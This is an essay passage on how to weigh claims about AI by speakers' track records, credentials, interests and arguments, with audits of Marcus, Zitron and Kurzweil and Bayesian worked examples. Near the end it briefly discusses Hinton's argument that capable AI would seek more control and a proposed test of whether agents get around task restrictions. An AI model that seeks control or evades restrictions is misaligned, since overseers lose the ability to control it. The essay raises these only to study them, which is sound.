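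Marcus has also made a prediction with specific tasks and a date, which tests his views better than an undated warning that deep learning is hitting a wall. In May 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that in 2029 AI would be able to do no more than two of five tasks. One was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen, and another was to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet. AI systems have since written very long proofs in Lean, so AI may well manage the mathematics task, but Marcus would lose only if it could also do at least two of the others.

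### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron runs a public-relations firm and writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry. He has no academic credentials in the field and has written that he did not "earn [his] stripes" in the traditional way. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's predictions and found that they were generally wrong.

In a talk in November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with their accounts:

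| Company | Revenue growth, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 | Profit growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 30% | 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 18% | 19% |

Zitron's evidence about Meta was an outside company's estimates showing a fall in Facebook's users, but Meta's own figures generally showed rising use of its products. He also called Google's forecast that its Gemini assistant would have 500 million users by the end of the year "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million. Luu points out that the two criticisms are inconsistent, because a company desperate enough to put AI everywhere could easily have reached 500 million users.

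Zitron gave no probabilities, so Luu inferred his confidence from his language, in some cases putting it above 99.999%. The exact number makes little difference to the score when a confident prediction is wrong. Brier scores run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), and someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens, while someone who gives it 1% scores 0.98.

*How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* reports that when *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his wrong predictions, he said he had learned a lot in the two years since 2024. Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025. Most of Zitron's predictions after that either could not be refuted or were about dates still to come. Zitron had written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time".

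In the same interview, Zitron put the true size of the language-model business at about $30 billion a year after removing "all of the insane financialization". By Epoch AI's figures, just three companies had a combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. Zitron could argue that much of that revenue is financialization, but he did not explain how to subtract it.

Luu is not a neutral judge. The audit calls much of Zitron's work nonsense, and Luu started it after seeing a post that mocked Zitron's record. But Luu took some care to be fair. The post listed as an error Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu also expects the audit to contain mistakes and has corrected one, after misreading a prediction about GPT-4.5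 as one about GPT-5.

Luu had previously examined well-known futurists, most of them technology enthusiasts, and thinks Zitron's reasoning is about as good as their average. One of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Luu thinks repeatedly predicting the end of AI progress is the same mistake as repeatedly predicting immortality.

### How graders change the score

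Kurzweil's score also depends a lot on who grades him. In 1999 he made a long list of predictions for 2009, and several people have since graded them. The table compares their results with those from different ways of counting the State of AI Report's forecasts.

| Forecasts | Grader or rule | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% |
| | Volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues | 43% |
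| | Luu | 7% |
| State of AI Report, 69 forecasts | Full hits only | 48% |
| | Half credit for partly right | 57% |
| | Partly right left out | 59% |
| | Partly right counted as right | 67% |

The volunteers' 43% includes predictions they rated only weakly true, and they judged a slightly longer list than Kurzweil did. But differences in the lists can't explain a range from 7% to 86%. Kurzweil gave himself credit if a technology existed in some form, while Luu gave credit only if the prediction came true as Kurzweil had described it, so an admirer and a critic can both cite a real figure.

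The choice of claims can matter just as much. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold claims with 99% confidence and all of them fail. The Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible. Now suppose the commentator also makes 90 safe claims with 99% confidence, such as that chatbots will still make mistakes next year, and all of them come true. The score improves to 0.10 and 90% of the claims are right, even though the ten claims that people argue over were all wrong.

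The trivial claims in the Marcus dataset raise his score in this way. Luu avoided the problem by leaving out predictions that were almost certain to come true, including the one about OpenAI. But that lowers Zitron's score and gives the grader a lot of discretion over what counts as having been obvious at the time. One solution is to count only claims that an informed opponent disputed when the speaker made them. Under that rule, Marcus would get no credit for predicting that he could find faults in GPT-4, because Alexander agreed with him.

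How an auditor chooses whom to audit also affects the results. For the earlier audit, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so Luu could not select the ones who had done badly. Luu noticed Zitron partly because someone was already making fun of Zitron's mistakes. AI critics who made dull, careful predictions are much less likely to be audited.

These two audits cannot show that Marcus's professorship makes him more reliable than Zitron, because their claims were chosen differently. AI models graded almost everything Marcus had written that looked testable, while Luu graded mainly the predictions for which Zitron is known. Marcus did best on the technical faults of language models and worse on the bubble. This could be because his training in cognitive science helps with the first subject and not the second, but claims that a current model has a fault are also easier to get right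 than predictions of a crash. To separate the two explanations, a grader would need claims by both men about the same questions, with the names removed.

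## How much weight to give the speaker and how much to give the argument

Most people who make claims about AI have no graded record of past claims, so a reader usually has to judge a new claim from other evidence. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, assessments of the two experts by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

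### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

An expert's argument usually includes some statements that a layperson can't check, which Goldman calls esoteric. The layperson may still notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though an unreliable one, because a skilled debater can seem better informed than they are.

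According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Goldman and his successors concentrate on judging the experts because people with less training are unlikely to settle the issue for themselves. Claims about what a chatbot can do are often an exception, because anyone can give it the task, but non-experts usually can't check claims about why it succeeds or fails.

Agreement from a second expert helps only if that expert might have disagreed had the first been wrong. If X asserts a claim and Y agrees, their combined evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

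[P(X asserts it | true) / P(X asserts it | false)] × [P(Y agrees | X asserts it, true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts it, false)]

Suppose X's assertion triples the odds that a claim is true. If Y repeats 80% of what X says, whether true or false, Y's agreement leaves those odds unchanged. If Y agrees with 80% of X's true claims but only 40% of the false ones, Y's agreement doubles them. Readers of AI news rarely know which case applies.

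Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. A university awards a doctorate when its examiners are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and knows what they regard as its basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore much weaker evidence that its holder is right about questions on which the examiners disagree, such as how capable language models can become.

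Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, because non-experts can sometimes check a claim later even if they couldn't judge it when the expert made it. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Many forecasts about AI can be checked within a year or two.

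### Argument screens off authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, makes the best-known case for judging the argument instead of the speaker. He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener gives the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. After both present equally good, full technical cases and the listener checks the references, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

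Yudkowsky explains this with a causal diagram:

Truth → Argument → Expert's belief

If a claim is true, there tends to be good evidence for it, and experts who see the evidence come to believe the claim. Someone who knows only that an expert believes it can infer that such evidence probably exists. But someone who has the evidence already has no need of that inference, so

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

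This is called screening off. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time it runs. Given only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. Knowing that the sprinkler is on raises the chance to 90%, and also learning that it is night doesn't change it.

An expert's field and presentation can together change how people judge a case for or against AI, even when the argument stays the same. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz gave about 500 Americans with management experience a case study about whether a company should adopt an AI system, followed by an expert's report for or against it. Some read a report attributed to a sociologist, and others read the same text attributed to a physicist, with its statements repeated in mathematical notation and a typeface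 that scientists use. The physicist's version added no argument, but it made managers more favourable to the system by 0.27 standard deviations when the report supported AI, and less favourable by 0.21 when it opposed AI. The experiment changed the notation, the typeface and the expert's field together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the physics doctorate.

### When the reader does not have the whole argument

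An argument completely screens off the speaker's authority only if the reader has all the evidence and can assess it. Yudkowsky concedes that this never quite happens, because judging one step of an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. Few people without training in linguistics would have noticed the gap that Hunter found in the experiment on impossible languages. Some questions also involve too much evidence for one person to check. Yudkowsky gives global warming as an example in a comment under the post, and says that a reader who tries to check everything will do worse than one who tries to decide which authorities to trust.

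Another commenter points out that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. For example, an engineer at an AI company may have seen an unreleased model do something but be forbidden to describe it. The diagram then needs a second path from the truth to the engineer's belief, through evidence the reader never sees, so the belief remains informative after the reader has heard the public argument. This is a reason to give weight to people with access to such evidence, but not to prize-winning professors who lack it.

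The third problem is that the speaker may have selected the evidence or invented it. Suppose a model answers 90% of a certain kind of question correctly. A critic who asks 50 of them can expect about five wrong answers, and could publish only those five. Every screenshot would be genuine, but a reader would think the model always fails. An enthusiast could do the same with five of the 45 correct answers. The reader therefore needs to know how the speaker chose the examples, and that depends on the speaker's honesty and care. A distinguished career is some assurance of both, though Chalmers had one and still mislabelled a placebo group in his review of vitamin C trials.

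### A worked example

Suppose someone says that a certain chatbot is bad at telling the time from photographs of clocks. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the chatbot misreads either half of such photographs, which would make the claim true, or one in ten, which would make it false. Before hearing from anyone, a reader gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. This prior amounts to odds of 3 to 7.

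First, a professor of computer science asserts the claim without evidence. Suppose professors make such claims 60% of the time when the claims are true (the hit rate) and 20% of the time when they are false (the false-alarm rate). The assertion then multiplies the odds by 60/20, or 3, raising them from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7, a probability of 56%. An anonymous blogger with the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 40% would multiply the odds by only 1.5, for a probability of 39%, which is 17 percentage points lower than with the professor.

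Next the reader picks ten photographs of clocks and tries them. If the chatbot misreads half of all such photographs, the chance of exactly five errors in ten is 24.6%. If it misreads one in ten, the chance is 0.15%. Five errors therefore multiply the odds that it misreads half rather than one in ten by about 165. A single error would divide those odds by about 40.

| Reader's probability that the claim is true | Nobody has made the claim | A blogger has | A professor has |
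|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 39% | 56% |
| After five errors in ten | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| After one error in ten | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

After the test, the professor's title makes a difference of half a point in one case and a point and a half in the other. It still matters because the table is based on the assumption that the professor knew something the test didn't reveal. If the professor's only evidence were the same ten photographs, the reader should use the first column regardless of who made the claim.

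Some readers can't run the test, perhaps because the company has withdrawn the model. The professor reports five errors in ten photographs. A reliable speaker would report what happened. Suppose an unreliable one, who picks awkward photographs or makes up the number, would report five errors 24.6% of the time whether or not the claim is true. If a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the professor is reliable, the report raises the probability that the claim is true from 30% to 80%. If the reader gives the blogger only a 50% chance of being reliable, the same report from the blogger raises it to 46%. The title now makes a difference of 34 percentage points, twice as much as it did for a bare assertion.

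A better test would hardly help this reader. With these assumptions, a report can multiply the odds by at most 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that the speaker is reliable. That limit is 10 for the professor and 2 for the blogger, so even a report of a perfectly decisive experiment would leave the reader at 81% if it came from the professor and 46% if it came from the blogger. A reason to trust the report more would help, such as the original photographs, a date, or a second test by someone who expected the opposite result.

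### Source and content together

This second calculation follows a model from Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), in which the strength of a report depends on both its content and the reliability of its source. The model multiplies the two, so a trustworthy source makes more difference to some arguments than to others.

The researchers tested whether people reason like this. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues, such as one in which Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. Dave cited either one experiment or fifty, which he had read about in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the number of experiments and the source affected the ratings, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* were more convincing than the two separate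 effects would suggest.

In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates read an advertisement for an energy drink called FIZZ, then an argument for it from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made a significant difference only for the argument of middling quality, which consisted of testimonials from athletes. When the argument was full of statistics, the watchdog and the spam email were about equally persuasive.

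Hahn and colleagues note that this pattern fits their model, because the source can add little when the argument is good enough. But the students had no way to check the statistics, which included a claim that independent tests had repeatedly proved that an ingredient made athletes faster. A spammer can make up test results as easily as testimonials. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If there was no difference, the students were treating an argument they couldn't check as if they had checked it. A precise benchmark score in an AI company's announcement could mislead readers in the same way.

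### Are appeals to experts worthless?

Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, argues that "an expert says so" is a bad reason to believe anything. It would be a good reason only if a claim were significantly more likely to be true because an expert made it, and Mizrahi thinks research shows that it isn't. He cites studies of clinical psychologists and Tetlock's work on political forecasters, as well as a Chicago hospital where emergency staff correctly identified 95% of heart attacks when they followed a fixed procedure and 75% when they used their own judgment. He compares relying on expert opinion to relying on a watch that is right 55% of the time, which he says nobody would trust.

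The watch is a poor example because being right 55% of the time is weak only when there are two equally likely answers. A 12-hour dial can show 720 different minutes, so a guess would be right about once in 720 tries, and a watch that showed the exact minute 55% of the time would be far better than guessing. Goldman makes a similar point about doctors, who have to choose among tens of thousands of medicines. An expert who picks the right answer out of 100 equally likely ones 55% of the time has raised the probability of being right from 1% to 55%.

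Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, replies that much of Mizrahi's evidence concerns predictions, which are riskier than most expert claims. A historian may be very reliable about past wars without being able to predict the next one. Seidel adds that the evidence comes almost entirely from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many causes interact, and that the results may not apply to physics. *Mizrahi and Seidel*, a commentary on the exchange, concludes that Mizrahi is right about predictions but that this is no reason to distrust expert opinion in general. The studies of forecasting and replication fit that distinction fairly well.

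In a later paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices. That may be true, but people with the same biases can still know different amounts. The British experts who forecast COVID-19 were overconfident, as the public was, but their estimates were much more accurate than the public's.

Mizrahi's other argument is that if there is evidence for an expert's claim, the listener can rely on it and "cut the middleman", and if there isn't, the listener shouldn't believe the claim. Mizrahi allows that a listener who can't see the evidence may still take its existence into account. But the listener usually learns that the evidence exists from the expert, and so still needs the expert. As Goldman puts it, a layperson may lack an expert's reasons and yet have good reasons to think that the expert has some.

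### Deferring to experts as a group

Mizrahi's criticism covers trust in single experts but not appeals to what most experts agree on. Lewis (2017) goes to the other extreme in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arguing that people should give almost no weight to the view they personally find most persuasive and should instead adopt an idealised consensus of experts. One reason is that each person's judgment is like a single reading from an imperfect instrument. Someone who has many readings from instruments at least as good has no reason to favour one just because it is their own.

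A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a shorter version of the essay, asks what happens if the experts on how to form beliefs reject this advice. Following the advice would then require rejecting it. This is mostly an objection to applying the rule without exceptions.

A more practical problem is that a consensus loses its value if everyone defers to it. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes simulations in which people estimate a cow's weight one after another. Each announces a guess equal to

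*D* × (average guess so far) + (1 − *D*) × (own observation)

The more people defer, the more slowly the average approaches the true weight, because the first person's observation counts for more. According to the formula, that observation still makes up about 52% of the average after a thousand guesses if *D* is 0.9, compared with 0.1% if nobody defers. People can avoid this by stating their own conclusion from the evidence separately from what they believe after hearing everyone else.

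Lewis's advice is harder to follow on AI than it sounds, because the consensus can depend on how the question is worded, as it did in Grace's surveys. For a question that nobody can test yet, the median view of many experts is still a sensible starting point, and a better one than the view of the most confident expert on television. For claims about what a chatbot can do today, readers can do better than the consensus by testing the chatbot themselves, for example by asking it to tell the time from ten photographs of clocks.

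### Three winners of the same prize

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun didn't sign, and the next month he told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous".

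If each laureate's opinion independently tripled the odds for their side, a two-to-one split would triple the odds for the majority's side. But Hinton and Bengio both say that recent language models changed their minds, so they were reacting to much the same evidence, and the second opinion adds less than the first. The count also depends on which laureates one includes. When equally credible opinions cancel out, the probability returns to whatever the other evidence supports, which need not be 50%.

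The prize is also for work on how neural networks learn, which they mostly agree on. Hinton argues that a capable system would find it useful to gain more control whatever its goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. LeCun answers that the desire to dominate comes from evolution and does not automatically come with intelligence, and that engineers can design AI systems with goals and safeguards that keep them under control. They are arguing about how well people could control machines that nobody has built, and none of them has had any feedback on that.

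Hinton's and LeCun's past forecasts don't settle their dispute either. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and LeCun was wrong about the object on the table. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no relation to people's estimates of extinction risk. Researchers can test part of the dispute by checking whether current AI agents try to get around restrictions that obstruct a task. Frequent attempts would count against LeCun's optimism about safeguards. Finding none would be somewhat reassuring, but it would be weaker evidence about much more capable systems.

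A reader can also judge a speaker's arguments before the outcome is known. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* does this with Yudkowsky's views, including his belief in a "fast take-off", in which AI improves very suddenly. Its main criticism of this belief is that great confidence in a fast take-off was unreasonable in the early 2000s, because supporters had not yet dealt with many possible arguments for slower progress. That criticism could be correct even if a fast take-off eventually happens.

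### Interests on every side

Goldman regards a conflict of interest as one of the easiest things for a layperson to discover. He cites a review of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Some of the difference could arise because companies fund studies of drugs that already look promising, but a reader would still be right to treat a favourable conclusion from a company-funded study with more caution.

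In AI, almost everyone who speaks often in public has something to gain. Companies attract investors by calling their models powerful and customers by calling them safe. Groups that warn of catastrophe raise money to prevent it, and critics sell newsletters to people who enjoy seeing the industry criticised. Hinton gave up his job at Google, which makes a financial motive for his warnings less likely, but a scientist can also become attached to a public role. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he dismissed those warnings, and later left to found a company developing an alternative to language models. Bengio runs a non-profit that works on safer AI and needs donors.

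Even when both sides have interests, some statements deserve more trust than others, depending on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. If a company would call its new model safe 95% of the time when it was safe and 80% of the time when it wasn't, its statement raises the odds that the model is safe by less than a fifth. OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 made things up was much more informative, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. Goldman also warns of biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to win funding. Outsiders have more trouble detecting these, because the experts they might ask share them.

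Motives matter less when others can repeat the test. OpenAI had much to gain from solving the Navier-Stokes problem, but a computer-checked proof is correct whatever the company's reasons for publishing it.

### One claim, five questions

In September 2025 Sutton argued that language models can't learn on the job and that making them larger won't change this. A reader can assess his claim by asking what kind it is, when he made it, which model he tested, how good his track record is, and which of his reasons others can check.

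The sentence contains a capability claim, "can't learn on the job", and a forecast without a date, "making them larger won't change this". The second is a claim of impossibility if he meant that making them larger could never change this. The capability claim describes the systems of September 2025, so a reader should recheck it for each later system. Patel names no model or test in his summary of the argument.

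A simple test of whether a chatbot learns from use would be to teach it an unfamiliar rule for filing documents, correct its mistakes over 20 examples, then start a new conversation and see whether it still follows the rule. An ordinary chatbot will fail with its memory features off, because using it does not change its parameters. If those features are on, it may pass by reading notes it saved earlier. Whether that counts as learning depends on how the term is defined.

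Nobody has collected and scored Sutton's predictions. His admirers often mention *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which he argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Developments since then have tended to support that view, but one well-remembered success doesn't show how often his predictions are right.

Sutton's main checkable reason is that a language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. This is true of ordinary chatbots and supports the capability claim, so a reader could accept that claim without relying on his credentials. It gives less support to the forecast, because developers can already update a model's parameters by training it on new data. The difficulty is doing this continually without damaging what it has already learned. Most readers can't judge how hard that is, and Sutton has worked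 on learning from experience for decades, so his opinion deserves some weight. Other specialists, many of them paid by companies that sell language models, expect to solve the problem without abandoning those models. A reader might therefore move a little towards Sutton's forecast because of his expertise, and should move much further if larger models keep failing a test that both sides agreed on beforehand.
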